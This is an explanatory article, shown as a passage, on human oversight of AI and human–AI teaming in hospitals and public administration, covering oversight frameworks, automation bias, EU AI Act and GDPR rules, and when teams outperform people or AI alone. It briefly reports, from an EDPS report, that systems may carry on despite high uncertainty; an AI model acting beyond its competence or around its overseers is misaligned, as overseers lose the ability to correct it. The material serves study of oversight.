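# Human oversight of AI and human–AI teaming in medicine and public administration

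## What is human oversight of an AI system, and what is human–AI teaming?

Human oversight of an AI system means that an organisation assigns particular people to monitor the system and step in to reduce the harm it may do. In human–AI teaming, a person and an AI system contribute to the same decision. Hospitals and public offices rely on both, often within a single job.

Suppose that during a radiologist's night shift, software flags a possible acute bleed on a head CT (a stack of X-ray slices through the skull). It moves the scan up the worklist, outlines a region and shows a probability. The radiologist looks at the images, decides whether the bright patch is blood, and signs the report. Now suppose a benefits officer has a list of claimants ordered by risk score, a number that ranks people by a predicted outcome, in this case fraud. The officer must choose whom to investigate with only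 a name, a score and a case file for each claimant, and will find out whether a claimant has cheated only after an investigation, if at all.

The radiologist and the officer both use AI to make decisions. Their employers probably also count on them for a different job, catching the AI's mistakes.

### A working definition

In 2025 a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to settle what human oversight consists of. The resulting paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. The work is often distributed across an organisation, and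 it is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe.

"Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned a person the task, trained them for it and made it part of how the organisation works. Distrusting the scores does not by itself make a benefits officer an overseer. "Distributed" means that several people may share the task. For example, one person watches single outputs, a specialist reviews borderline cases, and developers study the system's behaviour over months. Monitoring means continually comparing what the system does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening means acting on the results. The most obvious intervention is an override, a decision by a person that departs from the AI's output, but halting a process, escalating a case and retraining the system also count.

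"Effective" is the hardest requirement to meet because it refers to outcomes. A hospital cannot show that its oversight works by pointing to a name on a rota or the number of overrides. How much reduction in harm is "sufficient" is an open question. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the Dagstuhl meeting, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues record the view of the meeting's legal working group that any such threshold requires a normative judgement. They also describe oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation, after measures such as testing and good design. On their account, training and interface design make oversight possible but are not themselves oversight.

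Gaube and colleagues distinguish three grades of success, each harder than the one before. In the CT case they look like this.

Handover is the minimum, with the radiologist taking over when the software fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The software may handle images badly if the patient moved in the scanner or recently had brain surgery, for example, and the department then needs someone who can read the scan unaided. Handover depends on somebody noticing the limit. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists the assumption that this will happen among common misconceptions about oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) states that systems are often poorly equipped to judge their own limits and may carry on even when their uncertainty is high.

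Error detection applies when the software gives a wrong answer. For example, it marks a harmless calcification as blood, and the radiologist overrides it. A real bleed that the software does not flag is harder to catch, because the scan sits lower in the worklist and the lack of a flag suggests that there is no bleed.

Synergy is the highest grade of oversight. The radiologist rejects enough of the software's wrong flags, and accepts enough of its right ones, that the two together perform better than either would alone. Oversight at this grade must limit both the harm from the software and the harm people cause by interfering with correct outputs.

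The same framework divides oversight into layers by where in the organisation it happens. In the CT example, real-time oversight is the reporting radiologist correcting an output for one patient before the report goes out. Systemic oversight means watching the system's behaviour over many cases. Senior radiologists, clinical safety staff and system designers review alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports weekly or monthly. They can find problems that no single scan reveals, such as worse performance on one group of patients, and they can restrict, retrain or suspend the software. Compliance oversight belongs to compliance officers and regulators, who check the system against device regulation and contracts and can order retraining or withdraw approval.

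Information has to pass between these layers. A radiologist who overrides five false flags in a week corrects five reports, but the software will keep producing such flags until someone reports the pattern to people who can change the software.

Some definitions of oversight are narrower. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions as separate from oversight, though an overseer may also have these duties. The EDPS covers only real-time oversight, because a person can then still act before the output takes effect. The wider definition seems more useful for hospitals and welfare offices, where some of the worst failures can't be detected by looking at cases one at a time.

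### Approving, watching, and deciding on use

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) name three approaches to human oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. A person in the loop approves every output, for example by signing each CT report before it leaves the department. A person on the loop monitors the system as it runs and steps in when something looks wrong. For example, software may reorder a worklist throughout the night while a supervisor can restore the original order. The law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* explains that being in command includes deciding whether to use the system at all, as when a hospital board declines to buy the software or a city switches off its fraud score.

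Each arrangement fails in a different way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each decision the strongest and slowest form of control, but says it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Watching for exceptions is efficient but depends on vigilance, which declines over time. Setting objectives and reviewing totals, which the book calls being "over the loop", scales well but detects harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval reserved for high-value decisions and those affecting vulnerable people.

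On a narrower definition, approving outputs is not oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises a taxonomy by Baum and Laux that classifies people by their causal role. A person in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process yields no output without their contribution. A person on the loop is corrective, meaning that they stand outside the normal chain of events and can prevent, modify or override the output. Only the corrective role counts as oversight on this account. The distinction matters because a signature that the workflow requires is a step in production, and it protects the patient only if the signer also examines the software's finding and is ready to reject it. The legal concept is also narrower than the Commission's list, since Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers oversight during use by someone able to intervene.

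### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for a person in this position to reduce risk. There has to be an action that averts the harm (causal power). The overseer has to know that the harm is coming and which action would help (epistemic access). They have to be able to decide on that action and carry it through (self-control), and they have to want to (fitting intentions). For each condition, the EDPS report describes a real case in which it was not met.

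Poland's public employment services used a profiling algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser in such an office might see that a category was wrong and still be unable to change it. Sterz and colleagues call options like this "pseudo-options" and treat them as equivalent to a stop button that does not work.

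The courts of the Basque Country have a tool called EPV-R, originally a police instrument, that estimates the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. Judges have power, but they and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores, and in some instances they followed the tool without critical evaluation. According to Sterz and colleagues, overseers need enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose a remedy, though it need not be perfect.

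In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators also found that Uber's design did too little to keep the driver attentive. Sterz and colleagues illustrate a lack of self-control with a very similar case, in which overseeing autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders.

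Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many passed them on without proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS classifies this as a problem of intentions, but in real organisations the conditions for oversight tend to fail together. Staff working to such targets could equally be said to have had little practical power, and the Polish advisers also had too much work and too little training.

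Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. An employer who denies an overseer the power, the knowledge or the chance to stay attentive therefore has no good reason to blame the overseer afterwards. Gaube and colleagues warn that responsibility still shifts from designers and organisations to individual overseers, who become scapegoats.

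The four conditions are limited as a test because an overseer needs "sufficient" knowledge and a "sufficient" causal connection, and how much is sufficient depends on the context. Sterz and colleagues intend this vagueness and treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. A hospital still has to count harms to learn whether its oversight fails, but the conditions can help it find out why.

### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

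Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, is an obstacle to oversight even for people with the authority, the training and the best intentions. Radiologists reading mammograms have shown it in experiments. The bias grows as the machine gets better because, as Sterz and colleagues observe, it is rational to turn one's attention to other tasks when a system is nearly always right. If nothing bad follows for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

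The problem is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes chemical plants and flight decks where operators had gone from controlling a process to monitoring the machine that controlled it. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations. Meanwhile, the operator's skills fade from lack of practice. Someone who used to run the plant by hand but has since only monitored it may now be, in effect, a beginner, and will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the task calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first automated plants relied on the experience of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

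Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge noted from earlier studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer is used because it makes better decisions than people, it is also unclear what standard a person should use to judge those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". The suggested remedies included alarms, regular practice on simulators and a period of hands-on control in every shift. The most successful systems, which people rarely need to correct, may need the largest investment in operator training.

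How much of this applies depends on the job. The half-hour limit applies better to a safety officer watching a dashboard than to a radiologist who reads each scan. The loss of practice applies directly to the radiologist, and Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that using AI systems may undermine the expertise people need to oversee them. The "impossible task" looks worst for a benefits officer, who has little besides another guess to compare a fraud score with, whereas a radiologist can compare a flag with the image.

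### Counting errors

A few measures describe how well people and systems perform. Suppose the CT software processes 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a bleed, and a fraud model processes 1,000 benefit claims, of which 10 are fraudulent. The base rate is the share of cases that have the condition, here a bleed or fraud, so it is 10% for the scans and 1% for the claims. Suppose also that each system flags 90% of the cases that have the condition (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the other cases unflagged (its specificity). A false positive is a flagged case without the condition.

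| | 1,000 head CTs | 1,000 benefit claims |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the condition | 100 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Missed | 10 | 1 |
| False positives | 90 | 99 |
| Correctly left alone | 810 | 891 |
| Flags that are right | 90 of 180 (50%) | 9 of 108 (about 8%) |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is identical in the two columns. Yet half of the radiologist's flags are real bleeds, while eleven out of twelve people on the benefits officer's list have done nothing wrong. This difference comes entirely from the low base rate of fraud. A model that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate on these claims but would find no fraud.

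### Where oversight and teaming part, and where they meet

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and pursue a common goal. An AI system can belong to a team if it takes on a role and works interdependently with the other members. Calling it a teammate does not imply that it resembles a person. The committee prefers to compare human-AI teams to people working with animals, and it advises against giving AI systems human-like features. The term also does not imply that humans give up control, because a member can contribute to a team without commanding it. The committee holds that an effective team performs better than either member could alone.

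Synergy is both the standard for a team and the highest grade of oversight in Gaube and colleagues' scheme. In practice, though, a team can achieve synergy while the oversight fails at its purpose, as the CT example shows. Suppose a radiologist reviews the 180 flagged scans, and nobody rereads the rest. The radiologist correctly rejects 80 of the 90 false positives but mistakenly rejects 5 of the 90 real bleeds. Accuracy rises from 90% to 97.5%. If the radiologist working alone would have reached 95%, this is synergy as measured by accuracy. But the number of missed bleeds has risen from 10 to 15, so if the radiologist's task was to protect patients from missed bleeds, the review has made matters worse.

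The two roles also place conflicting demands on a person. A teammate has to rely on the system where it is good, while an overseer has to guard against it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* explains that an overseer therefore needs judgement at least partly independent of the system, and close collaboration weakens that independence. Interests can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must use an AI tool to find the best candidates while guarding against the tool's unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the manager cannot do both jobs well.

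One person can be both user and overseer, and often nobody else is available. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, "user" and "overseer" are roles, and the radiologist holds both. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) accepts this, provided the organisation keeps the roles distinct. Working inside the process makes people familiar with it but may reduce their critical distance. An independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer can provide that distance, as can a design that shows people where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark. AI agents, newer systems that carry out tasks in many steps, mix the roles by default because they ask their users for approval along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer.

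The overlap between oversight and teaming affects what we can learn from research. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that most work on interfaces has studied human–AI decision-making, with the aim of improving the joint result. A trial in which doctors and software together score higher is evidence about teaming, but an average score does not show which mistakes remained, so it cannot establish whether the doctors would have caught the software's dangerous errors.

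## What does the law require of human oversight?

The EU's AI Act probably contains the most detailed legal rules on human oversight anywhere. They apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and they divide duties between the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) and the deployer (the hospital or city that uses it). None of these duties is binding yet, because in July 2026 EU legislators postponed them to December 2027 for systems such as benefit-fraud scores and to August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Two other EU rules already apply to scoring systems, a ban on social scoring and data protection law's restriction on automated decisions.

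### Which medical and public uses are high-risk

One group of high-risk AI systems consists of products covered by certain EU safety legislation, and safety components of those products, where an outside body must assess the product before sale. Medical devices are the main example in health care. Software for detecting bleeds on CT scans will normally qualify, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview also mentions AI in robot-assisted surgery.

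The other route is Annex III, a closed list of sensitive uses. Point 5 includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also covers emergency triage, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Legislators included public benefits because claimants typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authority that provides them (recital 58). A separate heading for law enforcement covers tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, such as the Basque EPV-R.

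The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give many examples, and its *Essential Services* page lists the ones for point 5.

| What the system does | Status in the Commission's examples |
|---|---|
| Flags benefit claims that show signs of fraud, for a case handler to investigate | High-risk |
| Prioritises people for limited hours of home care | High-risk |
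| Prioritises patients in an emergency department, without diagnosing them | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim for care | High-risk |
| Gives a case handler facts from the file, such as the claimant's age | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports that the case handler must still review | Exempt |
| Chooses which office will assess an application | Outside point 5 |

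The exemptions cover systems on the list that do only narrow or preparatory work. They don't apply to systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating them from their personal data, so a fraud score for individual claimants will hardly ever be exempt.

These examples are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the consultation would run until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission planned a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the text still appears to be a draft.

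### What the provider has to build in

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

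Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For a radiologist with bleed-detection software they would look roughly like this:

- Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies. The radiologist knows that the software handles scans badly after recent brain surgery, and can tell when it starts to behave oddly.
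- Remain aware of automation bias. The radiologist knows that a missing flag makes a scan look more normal than it may be.
- Interpret the output correctly. A displayed probability of 70% has to mean something definite to the person who reads it.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

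Article 14 covers most of what Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. Its duties on understanding and interpretation give the overseer knowledge, and those on overriding and stopping give the overseer power. The rule on automation bias is much weaker, because it requires only that people can "remain aware" of the tendency, and someone who is aware of it may still give in to it at the end of a long shift. A provider might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. Article 14 also doesn't address whether overseers want to intervene, which is understandable in a rule for providers. An agency with targets like Robodebt's could buy a compliant system and still push its staff to approve debt notices without checking them.

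Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. It comes close only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd on camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law may waive this check as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum. For a fraud score or a flagged CT scan, the provider must make intervention possible, but whether anyone looks at a particular case depends on how the deployer organises the work.

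### What the hospital or city has to do

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Polish employment offices that prohibited overrides would not have given their staff the necessary authority. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act sets no limit on caseload, and deployers remain free to organise their own resources. Even a radiologist with thirty seconds per scan might count as supported until a regulator or court decides otherwise.

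The Act still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training, and this requirement matters more since legislators softened the general duty on AI literacy. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that staff who work with AI were sufficiently AI-literate. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, they need only take measures to support AI literacy and don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

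Article 26 also requires some systemic oversight. Deployers must monitor the system's operation, pass relevant information to the provider and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A hospital that saw a run of missed bleeds would therefore have to do more than correct the individual reports. A public authority may not use a high-risk system if it finds that the system is not in the EU's database.

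A city may need data on ethnicity to check whether error rates differ between ethnic groups, but data protection law heavily restricts the use of such data. The amending regulation allows deployers of high-risk systems to process it exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The regulation does not require anyone to carry out this check.

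Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make a decision about them, and the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The duty to inform doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only through product law. An agency that uses an AI fraud score in deciding a benefits claim must therefore tell the claimant, but Article 26 doesn't require a hospital to tell a patient that bleed-detection software analysed their scan.

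Medical devices fall outside Article 27 too. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of an Annex III system. The duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Recital 96 includes health care and social services among the public services, so a private hospital that uses AI to prioritise emergency patients would probably have to do an assessment. The deployer has to describe:

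- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often
- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they face
- how it will implement human oversight
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The deployer must then send the results of its assessment to the national market surveillance authority. The Act does not require the authority's approval, so a city can start using a fraud score without waiting for a reply. The Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments in November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that feedback is open until 15 January 2027 and that deployers will have to use the final version.

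### The timetable, and which systems may escape

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on social scoring |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as benefit-fraud scores |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
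| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The legislators justified the delay by saying that the means of compliance weren't ready. Providers who follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the EU recognises, are presumed to meet the Act's requirements. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities meant to enforce the rules. The legislators concluded that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification.

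Critics of the delay object mainly that systems released before the duties take effect may escape them. The duties apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky, who calls this "a loophole" and an incentive to release risky systems early. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives the example of a hiring tool that may stay outside the rules indefinitely if it goes on sale before December 2027.

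The final text supports them. The exemption covers a type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the start date can keep selling identical ones afterwards. The damage is limited for public authorities, because a city's fraud-scoring system must comply by August 2030 however old it is. Private clinics have no such deadline, so bleed-detection software that is on the market before August 2028 could remain exempt for as long as its design stays the same. Since software usually changes, the length of the exemption depends largely on which updates count as significant. Medical device law applies to these products even if they are exempt.

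The Act's requirements for medical AI may also shrink. The amending regulation requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. The Commission may limit Article 14, among other provisions, in this way, but only if overall protection does not fall. Lagodinsky warned during the negotiations that existing product laws lack safeguards specific to AI. If that is right, the Commission should find little equivalent protection on human oversight.

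### When a signature counts as human involvement

If a city requires an official to sign every decision based on its fraud score, the signature does not affect whether the system is high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. The human's role can help show that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory, but a provider can't avoid the rules just by adding a human to the process. In the fraud-flagging example, a case handler takes over every flagged claim, but the system is still high-risk because a flag can itself lead to further scrutiny, delay or suspension of payments.

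Under data protection law, by contrast, the role of the human can determine whether a rule applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and national or EU law with suitable safeguards. Public bodies will often rely on the last of these. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The amendments to the AI Act do not change Article 22.

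In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, so an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the agency about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and how scoring works in general, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

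The Court disagreed, reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from the agency, which would have made no decision, or from the bank, which would not know how the agency calculated the score.

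SCHUFA concerned private credit, so whether it extends to public benefits is not settled, but its reasoning carries over easily. The fraud model in the earlier example flags 108 of 1,000 claims, 9 of them correctly. If an officer investigates all 108, clears the 99 honest claimants and signs nine refusals, a person has decided those refusals, on evidence the officer gathered. But the model alone determined who was investigated, including the 99 honest claimants. Whether that selection falls under Article 22 depends on how much it affects them. A letter asking for one more payslip probably has too little effect, but suspending someone's rent money for three months very likely has enough. The officer's later signature comes too late to make the suspension a human decision.

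If the officer instead read all 108 files before choosing whom to investigate, and could drop a case without justifying it to a manager, the choice would have a real human element. An official who sees only a name and a score adds very little, however senior they are. A city that wanted to prove human involvement would need to show what its officers saw, how long they had and what happened to those who disagreed. A count of overrides would not be enough, since an officer may reject every tenth case just to look diligent.

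A signature can satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR without the city meeting the AI Act's requirements, because the signer also needs training and the five abilities listed in Article 14 of the AI Act. The policy scholar Ben Green raises a more basic objection, that requiring human oversight can make systems seem legitimate when they should not be used at all.

### The ban on social scoring

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, including social scoring, regardless of human oversight. The social scoring ban covers AI that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies if the resulting score leads to detrimental treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one in which the data arose. The ban applies to both private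 companies and public authorities.

A benefit-fraud score fits the ban's opening words quite well, since it classifies people by their characteristics and can lead to an unwelcome investigation. The usual argument that the ban doesn't cover it is that the agency has a legitimate purpose, checking entitlement, and uses data relevant to it, such as income and household size. An inquiry is also said to be a proportionate response to a suspicion. The Commission seems to accept this argument for many systems. One of its examples of a high-risk system, which it assumes "is not a prohibited practice", is a score that predicts fraud or long-term dependency from demographic, behavioural and financial data.

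That assumption fails for some scores. In its February 2025 guidelines on the ban, the Commission treats a fraud score for household allowances as prohibited when it relies on characteristics with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. Amnesty International argued in *Coded Injustice* (2024) that Denmark's system for detecting benefit fraud amounts to social scoring, but the Danish benefits authority rejected that assessment. In France, campaigners challenged a family-benefits score in court in 2024, relying mainly on data protection and discrimination law.

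Whether the ban applies therefore depends on which variables go into the score and what happens to people with high scores, details that outsiders can rarely see. A score based on undeclared income and followed by a request for documents is almost certainly lawful under Article 5, while one that draws on browsing habits and triggers home visits is probably unlawful. Most real systems fall between these examples, and their legal status will remain disputed until the Court of Justice rules on one.

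### The United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act is more permissive than the GDPR because it generally allows organisations to make significant automated decisions if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

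South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, broadly resembles the EU's approach. Its "high-impact" category includes medical devices and systems that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for services. Businesses that offer such AI must ensure human management and supervision, alongside risk management, user protection and documentation. Unlike the EU's law, the statute itself does not list what an overseer must be able to do. Fines are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

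The US has no general law of this kind, but human review can affect whether clinical software counts as a medical device there, which it can't under the EU's classification rules. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. This gives developers an incentive to make software transparent, but the condition doesn't require doctors to check the recommendations. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the bleed detector is a device in the US as well.

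US rules on coverage denials are stricter about who decides. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review any denial on grounds of medical necessity before the plan issues it. The federal agency in charge said in 2024 that plans may use algorithms to assist, but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances and not just on a larger data set. Since January 2025, California has gone further by barring health insurers' AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. The EU's high-risk list is less demanding here, since the Commission's examples put software that checks health insurance claims outside the list's insurance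 heading.

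## When do a person and an AI decide better together than either alone?

A law can require a person to review an AI system's output, but the review makes decisions more accurate only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. In experiments, human–AI teams on average perform better than the person alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Some teams do outperform both, mainly where the person alone is at least as good as the AI.

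### The break-even condition

Suppose that an AI system is right in a share *p* of cases and that a person reviews every output. The person wrongly overrides a share *w* of the correct outputs, and replaces a share *c* of the wrong ones with the right answer. The team is then right whenever a correct output survives the review or the person corrects a wrong one:

team accuracy = *p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

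The AI alone has accuracy *p*. Subtracting that from the team's accuracy leaves (1 − *p*)*c* − *pw*, which is the share of cases the person corrects minus the share they spoil. So the person adds accuracy only if

(1 − *p*)*c* > *pw*

If software reads 900 of 1,000 CT scans correctly (*p* = 0.90) and a radiologist corrects 40% of its errors (*c* = 0.40), the corrections add 40 correct readings. If the radiologist also wrongly overrides 5% of the software's correct readings (*w* = 0.05), 45 are lost, and the team's accuracy is 89.5%, slightly worse than the software alone. If *w* is 2%, only 18 are lost, and the team's accuracy is 92.2%.

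A radiologist who leaves 95% of correct outputs alone can still do net harm, because there are nine correct outputs for every error. The acceptable rate of wrong overrides falls as systems improve. If the AI's accuracy *p* is 0.97 and the radiologist corrects the same share *c* of its errors, the share *w* of correct outputs wrongly overridden must stay below about 1.2% to avoid net harm. At *p* = 0.99 the limit is 0.4%, or one wrong override in 250 correct outputs.

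Keeping *c* at 40% is probably generous, too. People pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right, and the errors that remain may be the hard ones. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that ambiguous cases can defeat both the clinician and the model. It cites Knight and Leveson's 1986 software experiment, in which 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed together substantially more often than if their errors had been independent.

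Errors can also spread from one partner to the other, so a model that has already seen the clinician's answer is a poor check on it. In 58 sampled cases from a clinical trial, a language model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first.

However, if the radiologist would have reached 94% alone, a team accuracy of 92.2% is not synergy, because the software has made the radiologist less accurate.

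*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves general conditions for a human–AI team to outperform the person and to outperform the AI. For a yes-or-no question, the condition for outperforming the AI is that more than half of the person's overrides are right. In the CT example, 40 of 85 overrides are right when *w* is 5%, which is too few, and 40 of 58 are right when *w* is 2%, which is enough. A hospital that learns the true diagnoses can check this condition in its own records.

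To know when to override an AI, a radiologist needs some clue that a particular output is wrong, beyond knowing that the AI is right 90% of the time. Campagner and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a rule based only on the two partners' overall accuracy generally cannot make them perform better together than either would alone.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all errors equally, but the errors a radiologist corrects may be more harmful than the ones they introduce, for example if the software misses bleeds and the radiologist orders unnecessary repeat scans. If each corrected error would have done ten times as much harm as each introduced one, then at *p* = 0.97 and *c* = 0.40 the radiologist could wrongly override up to about 12% of correct outputs and still reduce harm. A person can also raise accuracy but increase harm, like the radiologist in the earlier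 example who missed more bleeds.

Information that only the person has enters the formula through *c*. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a statistical formula may predict well whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. A benefits officer is in a similar position when a claimant produces a payslip that was not in the fraud model's data. An experiment that gives the person and the AI the same file excludes such information, so its results may understate what people can add at work. Information available only to the person may help explain the apparent synergy in a trial of a risk score in child protection.

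The formula also assumes that the AI gives a fixed output, which the person accepts or changes. A doctor who questions a chatbot helps determine its answers, so *p* depends partly on the doctor.

### What the experiments show on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the usual starting point for this question. It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes (each a measured difference in performance). The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and the tasks ranged from classifying images to writing text.

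The analysis reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in units of the spread of individual results. Zero means no difference, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Human–AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

That average combines gains and losses. Teams did better than either people or the AI alone when people were the stronger of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

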